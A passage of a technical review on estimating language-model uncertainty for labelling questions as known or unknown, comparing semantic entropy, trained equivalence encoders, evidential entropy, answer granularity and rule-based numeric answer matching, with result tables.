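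The question itself contributes less. When they retrained the encoder on answers without the question, the mean AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742.

For semantic entropy, two answers go into the same cluster if their similarity exceeds 0.5. Hoche and colleagues tested the method on six models and six datasets, three text-only and three with questions about images. Each model answered the three datasets of its type, giving 18 combinations. None of these models or datasets appears in the training data. For every question, they sampled 20 answers and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge whether the model's most likely answer matched the reference.

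The table gives AUROCs for semantic entropy and for the score based on the spread of the vectors.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, NLI classifier | Semantic entropy, trained encoder | Vector spread, untrained encoder | Vector spread, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.852 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.554 | 0.741 |
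| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.673 | 0.758 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.705 | 0.741 |
| Mean | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The count-based version of semantic entropy, which Tjandra and colleagues use for labels, improved by almost the same amount, from 0.612 to 0.724.

The trained encoder gave better results in 120 of 126 comparisons (seven uncertainty scores on 18 combinations each). Three of the six losses were on HotpotQA, for a score that uses the word probabilities of a single answer and doesn't compare answers. The other three were on ADVQA, for kernel language entropy, which uses the classifier's entailment probabilities as graded similarities instead of sorting answers into clusters. Semantic entropy improved in all 18 combinations, but for two of the three models on ADVQA the gain was less than 0.01, with a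 margin of error of about 0.02.

### A weak baseline

The largest gains are on the datasets where the NLI classifier did worst. Its AUROC was 0.488 on WebQuestions, no better than guessing, and 0.577 on TriviaQA, not much better. For Phi-3.5-mini, the AUROCs were 0.436 and 0.458, so the model's semantic entropy tended to be higher on questions it got right.

Other studies report much higher scores for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Abdaljalil and colleagues report 0.763, 0.803 and 0.786 for three models, and *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.828 and 0.817 for two others. The best of the three text models in the study by Hoche and colleagues reached 0.672. Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.790 across datasets that included TriviaQA, and it varied only between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families,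 though their main judge was GPT-3.5. The trained encoder's 0.840 is a gain of about 0.01 over the 0.828 figure, compared with 0.26 over the study's own baseline.

These comparisons are rough because the models, prompts, numbers of samples and definitions of a correct answer all differ. Abdaljalil and colleagues count an answer as correct only if an encoder gives it a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the reference. A long correct answer could fail that test, and the NLI classifier could also separate it from other answers with the same meaning. The resulting increase in entropy would then be wrongly counted as detecting an error, and the AUROC would be too high.

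Other studies also report low scores for NLI-based semantic entropy. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 when it is used alone. Tong and colleagues found 0.614 and 0.533 on SQuAD when the models were given the relevant passage, which they attribute to errors being rare in that setting. Neither finding explains a low score on TriviaQA.

Answer length probably explains part of the low baseline. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on the length or form of the answers because they wanted natural variety, whereas the answers Farquhar and colleagues worked with averaged 96 characters. If free-form answers made the classifier fail, the low baseline supports the diagnosis by Hoche and colleagues, but much of the gain might vanish for someone who prompts for short answers.

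Results on short answers support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found an AUROC of 0.871 for NLI-based clustering on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after trimming each answer to its final claim. *Anchor and Check* found that, on brief answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open, using a small NLI classifier instead of exact matching of lightly cleaned text lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. When answers are only a few words long, there may be so few paraphrases to catch that a judge's wrong merges do more harm than its correct merges do good.

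The way the classifier received the question could also have weakened the baseline. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before both answers. Hoche and colleagues write in their appendix that they joined each answer to the question, but their formula attaches the question only to the entailing answer. Under the formula, the classifier would have to decide whether a question and its answer entail a bare "Charles Darwin", which makes no claim on its own. The description of the tests on answer pairs does not mention the question, so the scores of 0.29 and 0.27 may partly reflect fragments that the classifier saw without context. The code was not yet public when the paper appeared, but running the baseline with the question before both answers would show whether the missing context lowered the scores.

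In the study, kernel language entropy used the same classifier on the same answers as semantic entropy, but reached 0.747 on TriviaQA compared with 0.577. Averaged over all 18 combinations, semantic entropy scored 0.610 with the classifier and 0.726 with the trained encoder. Kernel language entropy closed more than half of that gap, reaching 0.677 with the classifier. Much of the gap therefore came from turning each probability into a yes or no. A long and a short version of the same answer may get a low entailment probability that is still higher than the probability for two contradictory answers, and clustering discards that difference. This weakens the claim that the borrowed classifier is the main obstacle, at least for methods that can use graded scores. Refusal tuning as Tjandra and colleagues do it cannot use them, because it starts from clusters.

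### "Both correct" as a stand-in for "same meaning"

The training triplets treat all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning. This is reasonable when a question has a single short answer, but not when several different answers are correct. For example, "warm blood" and "hair" are both acceptable answers to "What do mammals have in common?", and an encoder trained on that pair learns to merge them. If the model that graded the answers was lenient, such as by accepting a vague answer alongside a precise one, the encoder will learn to merge those answers too.

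Two wrong answers to a question may or may not agree, so Hoche and colleagues never pair them in the loss. Yet most samples are likely to be wrong on the questions that should get the label "unknown", and the entropy on those questions depends on whether the encoder can tell one wrong answer from another. If the question were "What is the capital of France?" and the encoder put Madrid and Lyon in the same cluster, the entropy would be too low and the question might not get that label.

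The direct evidence is a single example that compares pairs of sentences differing only in word order. The encoder gave a similarity of 0.980 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France, and 0.975 to two that both name Paris. This suggests that the encoder can recognize a repeated false answer, but the example does not show whether it distinguishes between different false answers.

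The AUROCs are some indirect evidence that the encoder does not regularly merge different wrong answers. If it did, questions the model gets wrong would have low entropy, and an AUROC of 0.840 on TriviaQA would be hard to reach.

The encoder might also score well by recognizing correct answers instead of judging equivalence, because it trains on correctness labels and the AUROC measures how well a score predicts correctness. The version trained without questions is evidence against this, since its AUROC was only 0.017 lower even though nobody can tell whether "Charles Darwin" is correct without knowing the question. Using different grading models for training and evaluation also helps, although both are language models and could share some mistakes.

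### From a better ranking to better labels

Hoche and colleagues show that the trained encoder is better at ranking questions by uncertainty, but they did not train any model to abstain. Refusal tuning with a fixed threshold depends on the entropy values themselves.

A stricter similarity cut-off can improve the ranking of questions even though it splits some answers that mean the same thing, because it also separates more answers that really differ. With the count-based version of semantic entropy, the mean AUROC rose steadily from 0.656 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7, the strictest tested. But a correct sentence and a bare name had an average similarity of only 0.57, so a cut-off of 0.7 would split the typical pair of that kind. The main results use a cut-off of 0.5 to avoid choosing the setting on the test data.

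The splits would still affect the labels, because two wordings that the judge never matches can push a known question over the entropy threshold. Anyone using the encoder for refusal tuning would have to retune that threshold for each similarity cut-off. Labelling a fixed share of questions "unknown", as R-Tuning-U does, would benefit more directly from the encoder, because it uses only the ranking of questions by entropy.

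## Partial answers and answers at different levels of detail

Requiring entailment in only one direction would put the short and long answers about Darwin in the same cluster. This is safe when the extra detail is irrelevant to the question, as the year is when someone asks who wrote the book, but much less safe when the samples disagree about the detail.

Suppose the question is where a singer was born. Ten samples give "Dallas, Texas" three times, "Texas" four times and "Houston, Texas" three times. "Dallas, Texas" entails "Texas", because anyone born in Dallas was born in Texas. "Texas" does not entail "Dallas, Texas", because Texas has other cities. "Dallas, Texas" and "Houston, Texas" contradict each other.

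All ten answers agree on the state, but three also name Dallas and three name Houston. No single set of clusters can represent both the agreement and the split, because the four "Texas" answers don't fit correctly anywhere. In their own cluster, they count as disagreeing with the city answers, though they are compatible with both. In the Dallas cluster, they count as support for a city they don't name. Putting all ten answers in one cluster treats Dallas and Houston as the same place.

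Which distortion does least harm depends on what the person asking wants to know. The model has the answer for someone who wonders whether the singer is a Texan, but not for someone who wants to search a city's birth records.

Level of detail is hard to determine even outside such examples. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues built *Granuscore* (2026), a measure of how specific an answer is, from questions whose correct answers range from precise to vague. "England" appears 487 times in that data. Its average position is 3.25 on a scale from 1 (the most specific answer to a question) to 4 (the least), but its position varies from question to question. People also disagree about which of two answers is more specific. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026), two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 68% of them.

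### What the strict rule counts

The two-way rule splits the sampled answers in the Texas example into clusters of four, three and three, with a semantic entropy of 1.09. The question is therefore labeled "unknown" at every threshold from 0.25 to 1.

Of the ten answers, four name only the state and six also name a city. This difference in detail contributes 0.67 to the entropy. The six answers that name a city split evenly between Dallas and Houston, which adds $0.6 \ln 2 \approx 0.42$. More than half of the total therefore comes from how much detail the answers happen to contain.

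Even if all six had named Dallas, the 0.67 would remain, and the question would still be labeled "unknown" at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.50, although no two answers would conflict. A person who names only the state might be unsure of the city, so the 0.67 could carry some information. But the strict rule treats it the same as a contradiction.

### One-way entailment and the order of the samples

The code that Farquhar and colleagues released for semantic entropy has a setting called `strict_entailment`, which applies the two-way rule when it is on. When it is off, the rule is looser, and two answers match if the judge finds entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither.

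Under the looser rule, "Dallas, Texas" matches "Texas" and "Texas" matches "Houston, Texas", but the two city answers don't match each other. Matching is therefore not transitive, even with a perfect judge, and the clusters depend on which answer comes first. The table assumes that an answer matching several clusters joins the oldest.

| Rule | First answer in the sample | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Label at 0.25 and 0.50 | Label at 0.75 |
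|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | any | 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | unknown | unknown |
| One-way | "Texas" | 10 | 0 | known | known |
| One-way | "Dallas, Texas" or "Houston, Texas" | 7, 3 | 0.61 | unknown | known |

If the ten answers arrive in random order, "Texas" comes first 40% of the time. At a threshold of 0.25 or 0.50, the question would be labeled "known" in those orderings and "unknown" in the rest.

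A single vague answer can do more damage than this. Suppose nine of ten sampled answers are different Texan cities and the other is "Texas". If "Texas" comes first, the other nine join its group and the entropy is 0. If it comes anywhere else, it joins one city's group and the entropy is 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30. At almost every threshold, the label then depends on where "Texas" comes in the order.

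The clustering code that Tjandra and colleagues print would add another source of variation. Whenever a new cluster opens, the code compares the cluster's first answer with all later answers, including those already in a cluster, and moves any that match into the new one. They used the two-way rule, under which a perfect judge would never cause a move. Under the one-way rule, a "Texas" that had joined Dallas would move to Houston if it came after the first Houston answer. The clusters could then be seven and three, six and four, or five and five.

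One way to remove the dependence on order is to keep merging clusters as long as any answer in one matches any answer in another. In the Texas example, this always gives a single cluster and an entropy of 0. But just one "Texas" in the sample then makes Dallas and Houston count as the same answer.

### Letting one cluster contain another

A judge can also record that one answer is a vaguer version of another without merging them. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. In their example, a model is asked whose coronation William Walton's march *Crown Imperial* was for, and it gives five distinct answers: "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The correct answer is George VI. "Queen elizabeth ii" entails "queen elizabeth", but not the reverse. They call the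 doubt left by a vague answer "partial ignorance".

Their method, EVSE, also accounts for answers that the model could have given but that did not turn up in the sample. It works as follows:

1. Sample five answers and record the probability that the model assigned to each distinct text. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall belongs to answers outside the sample.
2. Run an NLI classifier on every pair in both directions. Merge answers that entail each other, directly or around a longer loop. Where entailment runs one way only, keep the clusters apart and note the relation.
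3. List the separate meanings that the clusters could refer to. In the example, these are George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII, and anyone else.
4. Assign each cluster's probability to the set of meanings it covers. "Queen elizabeth" covers two of them. The shortfall goes to the set of all five.
5. Divide each set's probability equally among its members, and compute the entropy of the result.

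The fourth step comes from evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among them.

In the example, the two spellings of George VI have a combined probability of 0.5 and the other three answers have 0.1 each, which leaves 0.2 for unsampled answers. Elizabeth II gets 0.19, made up of 0.1 from her own cluster, 0.05 from "queen elizabeth" and 0.04 from the shortfall. The entropy is 1.27 in natural logarithms (the paper gives 1.83 in base 2). In a second scenario, every sampled answer has half the probability, so the shortfall is 0.6 and the entropy rises to 1.52. Ordinary semantic entropy is the same in both scenarios because it rescales the sampled probabilities to add up to 1. The paper gives its value as 2, which is the base-2 figure for five separate answers. The four clusters in the example would give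 1.55, or 1.07 in natural logarithms, in both scenarios.

The vague answer itself contributes little to the entropy. If no probability were left for unsampled answers, the method would give an entropy of 1.04, compared with 1.07 from strict clustering. Dividing the vague answer's probability equally is also a crude guess about what it means. George VI was crowned in 1937 alongside his wife, who was also called Queen Elizabeth, so "queen elizabeth" may be partly right.

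In the Texas example, again with nothing left for unsampled answers, the method divides the 0.4 for "Texas" equally among Dallas, Houston and the rest of the state. The entropy is 0.99 regardless of the order of the answers, compared with 1.09 under the strict rule, but the question is still labeled "unknown" at thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. EVSE still measures uncertainty about the most specific meanings, so the agreement on Texas lowers its score only slightly.

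### The EVSE experiments

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested EVSE on ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible. GPT-4o-mini compared one additional low-temperature answer with the reference answer to decide whether the model knew the answer. Each of the 40 combinations of model and dataset used 500 questions.

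The table gives the average of the 40 AUROCs reported for EVSE and for each of its seven baselines.

| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EVSE | Entropy with one-way relations and unsampled answers | 0.793 |
| Kernel language entropy | Spread of answers, using graded similarities | 0.781 |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over clusters, weighted by text probabilities | 0.775 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Entropy over clusters, from counts | 0.768 |
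| Unobserved-answer probability | Probability left for answers outside the sample | 0.756 |
| Token predictive entropy | How improbable the sampled texts are, ignoring meaning | 0.750 |
| p(True) | The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.687 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors | 0.678 |

EVSE scored higher than semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 combinations, tied in one and lost in two. The average gain was 1.8 points, smaller than the margin of error on most individual results, so the evidence for EVSE is the consistency of the gain. A binomial test on the win rates gave p-values below 0.01 against every baseline. That test treats the 40 results as independent, but they are not, because ten models answered questions from the same four sources. On the instruction-tuned models alone, EVSE's advantage over kernel language entropy was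 not significant.

Most of the gain probably comes from the unsampled answers. Answers to SVAMP are numbers, so one is seldom a vaguer version of another, yet the average gain over semantic entropy was 2.0 points there, compared with 1.5 on TriviaQA and 1.9 on the other two datasets. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared five ways of computing an entropy in the last step but did not test the method without the one-way relations.

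They also counted how often clustering contradicted the judge's verdicts on pairs of answers. On TriviaQA, ordinary semantic entropy put two answers that did not entail each other into one cluster about 0.006 times per question for one model and 0.012 times for another. Failures of transitivity are therefore rare under the two-way rule, at least with five short answers. This supports Kuhn and colleagues' impression that order makes little difference to their method. The result doesn't extend to the one-way rule, which isn't transitive even with a perfect judge.

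The unsampled answers could help when a model repeats the same false answer, a problem that grouping cannot solve. Asked which author created Sergeant Cuff, one Falcon model predicted Charles Dickens (the right answer is Wilkie Collins), and its semantic entropy was 0. The entropy was also 0 for a question about the astronomical term albedo, which the model got right. EVSE, converted to natural logarithms, is 0.33 for the first question and 0.20 for the second, so a threshold of 0.25 would separate them. Two examples from an appendix are weak evidence, but with EVSE a question that gets a repeated false answer at least has a chance of being labeled "unknown".

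Using EVSE for refusal tuning would require access to the model's token probabilities and work best with short answers. Long texts have very low probabilities, so nearly all the weight would go to unsampled answers even when the model knows the fact well. This is a serious obstacle for full-sentence answers, where better grouping helped Tjandra and colleagues most.

### Incomplete lists

Lists produce the same one-way pattern. In the Simple Simon example from the Llama judge's prompt, the answer that adds a horse, a cow and a fox entails "He met a pie-man", but the shorter answer does not entail the longer one. The two-way rule therefore separates the two answers, while the one-way rule merges them.

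In the nursery rhyme, Simon meets only the pieman. The horse, the cow and the fox are made up, so the strict rule correctly separates the two answers. But the entailment results would be the same if the long list were correct and the short answer had left out three items, so they can't be used to tell a false addition from an omission.

Omissions alone can push the entropy for a well-known list over the threshold. The prompt that Tjandra and colleagues use to request short answers includes the question of which countries make up the G7, with an answer that names all seven. If a model never names a wrong country but independently leaves out each of the seven 5% of the time, about 70% of its answers will be complete. If ten samples contain seven full lists and three that each omit a different country, the strict rule gives an entropy of 0.94, so the question is labeled "unknown" at thresholds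 of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The entropy is this high because the small uncertainty about each country adds up across the list.

The one-way rule would merge all ten answers if a full list came first. If the first answer lacked Italy and a later one lacked Japan, neither would entail the other, so the rule would start a second cluster.

Comparing lists item by item avoids the problem, because an omission then affects only the missing item. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for long texts such as biographies. It uses an NLI classifier to check each sentence of one sampled answer against the other samples. A sentence whose average verdict is "neutral" may be irrelevant to the other answers, or it may mix claims that need separate checking. If the gap between the average probabilities of entailment and contradiction exceeds 0.1, the method splits the sentence into single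 facts and checks each one. Otherwise it leaves the sentence out.

Removing this step made the scores track factual accuracy less well, as did giving every such sentence the same intermediate score. The method rates the reliability of one long answer, so refusal tuning would still need a rule for turning those ratings into a label.

### What a model knows at a coarser level

Strict clustering may label a question "unknown" even when the model knows something useful about the answer. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tried to measure such partial knowledge. They took about 12,000 questions about people, places and works, each with one reference answer, and had a language model write vaguer versions of each answer using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the accepted answers became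 Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. In this kind of test, which they call GRANOLA QA, an answer is correct if it matches any level of detail, and a separate informativeness score is lower for vaguer matches.

When the models answered in the usual way, accepting the vaguer answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because nearly all their answers were specific, including the wrong ones. Decoding with response aggregation (DRAG) is meant to draw out the vaguer knowledge. It samples several answers and has a model state what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

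With ordinary decoding, the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 answered 50% of questions wrongly. DRAG and the methods that let the model say "I don't know" all reduced this to between 35% and 37%. With the "I don't know" methods, refusals reached about 20% and vague correct answers stayed near 5%. With DRAG, refusals made up 7% and vague correct answers 20%. This difference was largest for obscure subjects. The model therefore seems able to give a vaguer but correct answer to many of the questions that the "I don't know" methods refuse.

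They also found that a similarity score cannot replace reference answers at several levels of detail. BLEURT, a learned measure of how closely a text matches a reference, averaged 0.83 for specific correct answers, 0.28 for vague correct ones and 0.26 for wrong ones. If the reference is "Dallas", the vague answer "Texas" would typically score about as low as a wrong answer. An equivalence judge based on similarity could have the same weakness.

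A model may also reach a vague answer without knowing the fact. Yona and colleagues point out that anyone could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of a person with a Russian-sounding name. A vague enough answer, such as "Earth", is always right, so if agreement at any level of detail were enough, every birthplace question would be labeled "known".

### "Texas" or "I don't know"

The Texas example has two defensible training targets. The model could learn to refuse, because the question was about a birthplace and it cannot consistently name a city. It could instead learn to answer with the state, which it can identify.

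| Treatment of the ten answers | Label | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| The question as asked is unknown | unknown | "I don't know the answer." |
| The model knows the coarse fact | known, at the level of the state | "She was born in Texas." |
| One-way merging, with the usual target | known | The model's low-temperature answer, possibly "Dallas, Texas" |

The last row should be avoided because loosening the clustering rule without changing the usual target would train the model to name a city that appeared in three of ten samples. When the samples agree only on the state, the target must be the state.

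Ellinger and Groh build targets of this kind. They asked four models for the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 prominent people, sampling 20 answers per question. A program matched each answer to a hierarchy, which for places goes from city to region, country and continent. The target is the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers support, inside a sentence adapted from the model's own answers. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value has that much support, the target is "I don't know". For Xi Jinping's birthplace, one model answered Fuping in Shaanxi, while the reference answer is Beijing. All 20 samples placed it in the People's Republic of China, and the tuned model learned to give the country as its answer.

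This rule must also specify how to count the "Texas" answers. If six answers are "Dallas, Texas" and four are "Texas", Dallas has 60% support, so the target would be "Texas" even though no answer named another city.

Ellinger and Groh's utility score is between 0 and 1 for a correct answer, depending on how specific it is, 0 for a refusal, and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the results for places, with utility multiplied by 100.

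| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after | Utility before tuning | Utility after | Utility with one fixed level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 31.1% | 47.6% | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 44.1% | 31.9% | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% | 65.4% | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.5% | 61.0% | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

The last column shows how the untuned model scores when all its answers are cut back to the single level of detail that scored best on the test questions. The three smaller models beat this score after tuning, which suggests they learned something more useful than answering vaguely every time. Gemma, the largest, gained nothing on places.

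On other kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or owns a company, tuning Gemma to give coarse answers made it worse in one important way, by making it less likely to refuse. A language model that compared the two versions' answers judged the untuned model's answer better 1,103 times. In 916 of those cases, the tuned model had given a wrong answer where the untuned model had refused.

The scoring rule shows when a coarse answer is worth giving. If a correct answer earns $G$ and the model is right with probability $p$, answering beats refusing when $pG > 1 - p$, or

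$$p > \frac{1}{1+G}$$

For dates, the rule rewards each narrowing of a 1,000-year window, so a full date earns 1, a year 0.54 and a century 0.18. The model should therefore give a full date only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, a year only above 65% and a century only above 85%. Ellinger and Groh require 80% agreement at every level. If answers were right as often as they agreed, a century with exactly 80% support would be worth less than a refusal. This is a reason to require more agreement for vaguer answers. The one-way rule does the opposite when it groups the other answers with the vaguest one.

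Samples can also agree on a wrong answer at any level of detail. For the birth date of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893, all 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898, and the tuned model learned to answer 1898.

The results do not show which target is better, because the main comparison includes no model tuned only to answer or refuse. A fair test would also need a different grader from the one Tjandra and colleagues used. Their grader checks whether the proposed answer means the same as an expected answer. If the expected answer is Dallas, "Texas" would probably be marked wrong, and a model that gave that answer would score worse than one that refused. The accuracy-engagement distance would then favour refusal because of how the grader treats partial answers, regardless of what users prefer.

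## Numbers, dates and units

Numeric answers are prone to both kinds of grouping error, because one number can be written in many ways and changing a single digit can change the meaning. "1,000,000" and "one million" are the same number but share no characters. Two sentences about the length of a bridge can differ by only one digit and contradict each other.

| First sampled answer | Second sampled answer | Same meaning? | Error if the judge goes by appearance |
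|---|---|---|---|
| "1,000,000" | "one million" | yes | split |
| "5 km" | "5,000 m" | yes | split |
| "7/20/1969" | "20 July 1969" | yes | split |
| "0.5" | "1/2" | yes | split |
| "The bridge is 1,280 metres long." | "The bridge is 1,230 metres long." | no | merge |

If the judge groups answers by how they are written, a model that always gives a road's correct length, half the time in kilometres and half in metres, looks as uncertain as one guessing between two different lengths.

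Dates and numbers can make up a large part of a dataset's answers. In SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions, 32.8% of the answers are dates and 15.3% are numbers (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

### NLI classifiers and changed digits

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) directly tests NLI classifiers on quantities, using five sets of sentence pairs in which the verdict depends at least partly on a quantity. Three sets use real text, such as news reports and Reddit headlines, and two were generated by rule from arithmetic problems. Nine published NLI models did no better on average than always guessing the most common label. On the pairs that required simple arithmetic, where guessing scores 50%, none scored above 50.7%.

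The most relevant experiment for clustering used news sentences. Ravichander and colleagues took pairs in which the first sentence entailed the second and changed one number in the second, for example from 79 deaths to 80. This gave 218 contradictory pairs. The best model, an early version of GPT trained for the task, got 72.04% of the original pairs right but only 51.18% of the changed ones. "Neutral" verdicts made up 42.7% of its mistakes on the changed pairs. These would do no harm in clustering, since "neutral" also keeps two answers apart. The other mistakes must have been verdicts of entailment, on about 28% of the changed pairs. The rate of wrong merges would have been lower under the two-way rule.

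Q-REAS, a program written for comparison, extracts the quantities and compares their values. It was right on 98.1% of the changed pairs but only 75.36% of the unchanged ones. As an equivalence judge, it would almost never merge two different numbers, but it would often split answers that agree.

These models are several generations older than the DeBERTa classifier in current labelling pipelines, so the percentages are out of date. EQUATE also leaves out pairs that depend only on time, so it has little bearing on dates.

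### Answer verifiers

More recent tests concern answer verifiers, which check a model's answer against a reference answer. Researchers use verifiers to score benchmarks and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. A verifier's task is close to an equivalence judge's, except that one of the two answers is known to be correct.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models on 24 question sets and drew training and test data from them. GPT-4o labelled every test response twice, and people then checked all of them. The researchers also rewrote the answers to maths problems in several equivalent forms. They compared small models trained on this data with GPT-4o and with rule-based programs such as Math-Verify, an open-source tool from Hugging Face. They note that such programs struggle to match even "one hundred" with "100".

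In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, VerifierBench, from more than 1.3 million responses. They discarded every response on which three small judges agreed, then those on which a larger judge gave the same verdict under several prompts. People labelled the rest, and most of the difficult cases went into the test set.

| Verifier | *xVerify* test, maths | *xVerify* test, short answers | VerifierBench, maths | VerifierBench, average of four subjects |
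|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 86.7% | 71.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 96.2% | 63.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.6% | 97.5% | 61.7% | 79.8% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | – | – | 84.1% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on maths is 95.8% in one test but 63.9% on VerifierBench, mostly because VerifierBench keeps only the cases that judges find hard. About six in ten VerifierBench responses are wrong, so a judge that rejected every response would score around 60% overall. Neither test gives the error rate to expect on ordinary sampled answers. The maths questions include formulas as well as plain numbers. VerifierBench also excludes numerical answers when it is debatable how close they must be to count as correct, which is the question that nearby figures raise in clustering.

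Rules can err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and language models by accepting wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) checked 500 answers to competition maths problems with both. The rule-based verifier rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The LLM verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The rules rejected the correct answer 0.028672, for example, because the reference was the fraction 448/15625. The same mistake in clustering would be a split error.

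The only example given of the LLM verifier's 168 wrong acceptances is a garbled solution with an empty final box, not a confusion between two numbers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a newer judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on cases built for the purpose, including 36 integers that were off by one, nine answers with added leading zeros and 14 variants of notation. The judge made three mistakes in total, all on empty answers. This suggests that a current LLM judge with a clear prompt can usually tell 79 from 80. However, no errors in 36 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, and the test did not cover paraphrases or quantities that need a calculation.

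### Comparing values by rule

The rule-based alternative replaces the judge's reading of the two texts with a comparison of two values. It has four steps.

1. Extract the number that answers the question. This is easy for a bare figure and harder for a sentence that also mentions a year or a second quantity. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark about numerical values in Norwegian law, avoids the problem by reading only a marked answer line and requiring exactly one number on it.
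2. Rewrite the number in one notation. The program removes thousands separators, turns number words into digits and evaluates fractions. It also has to know the local convention, since "1,000" is a thousand in English and one in Norwegian, where the comma marks decimals.
3. Convert the unit, so that "5 km" and "5,000 m" both become 5,000 metres. Q-REAS sometimes failed here because it could not connect "m" with "meters".
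4. Compare the two values, and count them as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance.

Rule-based comparison can work very well when answers are tightly controlled. The *norregel* scorer, which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a millionth, classified all 49 awkward formats and 800 synthetic answers as its designers expected. Free-form answers are harder to compare. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based verifiers reject over details as small as the spaces in "f(x) = 2 x" or a plus sign before an infinity symbol. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, which it uses for rewards, can still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

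A failed parse usually splits answers that mean the same thing, but the conversion steps can also merge answers that differ. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an LLM judge to ignore missing units when it compares numbers. This is sensible when a reference answer fixes the unit, but when sampled answers are compared with each other, a bare "5" would match both "5 km" and "5 miles".

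Some answers can't be compared without looking at the question. "7/20/1969" can only be 20 July, but "7/6/1969" is 7 June in Britain and 6 July in the United States, and "1/2" might be a half or a date. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge should reject an equivalent but unsimplified formula if the question asked for a simplified one. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes repairing the grader of a financial-report benchmark because it mishandled signs, units and precision. The new version accepts unit conversions only where the financial context supports them, and any precision the question asks for overrides the other rules. The researchers still dropped 377 questions because they could not determine the right answer from the source documents.

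### Tolerances that chain

A tolerance is meant to put 1,000,000 and 1,000,400 in one cluster, but closeness doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. For example, suppose the sampled answers are 100, 104 and 108, and a cluster includes any answer within 5% of the one that opened it. Both 100 and 108 are within 5% of 104, but 108 is 8% above 100. All three therefore share a cluster if 104 comes first, but 108 gets its own if 100 comes first. The label can thus depend on the order of the samples, as with "Texas" between Dallas and Houston.

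Rounding every number before comparing makes the grouping independent of the order of the answers, but it can separate close numbers at arbitrary cutoffs. To the nearest ten, 104 rounds to 100 and 106 rounds to 110, so 104 is grouped with 100 but not with 106, which is closer.

A percentage tolerance also doesn't work for some numbers. Five per cent of 1969 is 98 years, so a program that treated years as quantities would put 1969, the year of the moon landing, in the same cluster as 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first flight. If the correct count is 25 games, a 5% tolerance would accept 24, which is wrong.

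Ravichander and colleagues used a more selective rule in Q-REAS, widening a value by 2% only if the text contains a word such as "about" or "roughly". This rule can still link answers that don't match each other, since "about 100" matches both 99 and 101.

### The two rules of SimpleQA

Benchmark designers must also decide how closely a number must match the reference answer, and two versions of SimpleQA use different rules. In the original, Wei and colleagues tell an LLM grader that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120k, 124k and 115k pass, and 113k fails. Another example in their prompt contradicts this rule, because 1.75 passes for a height of 1.73 metres.

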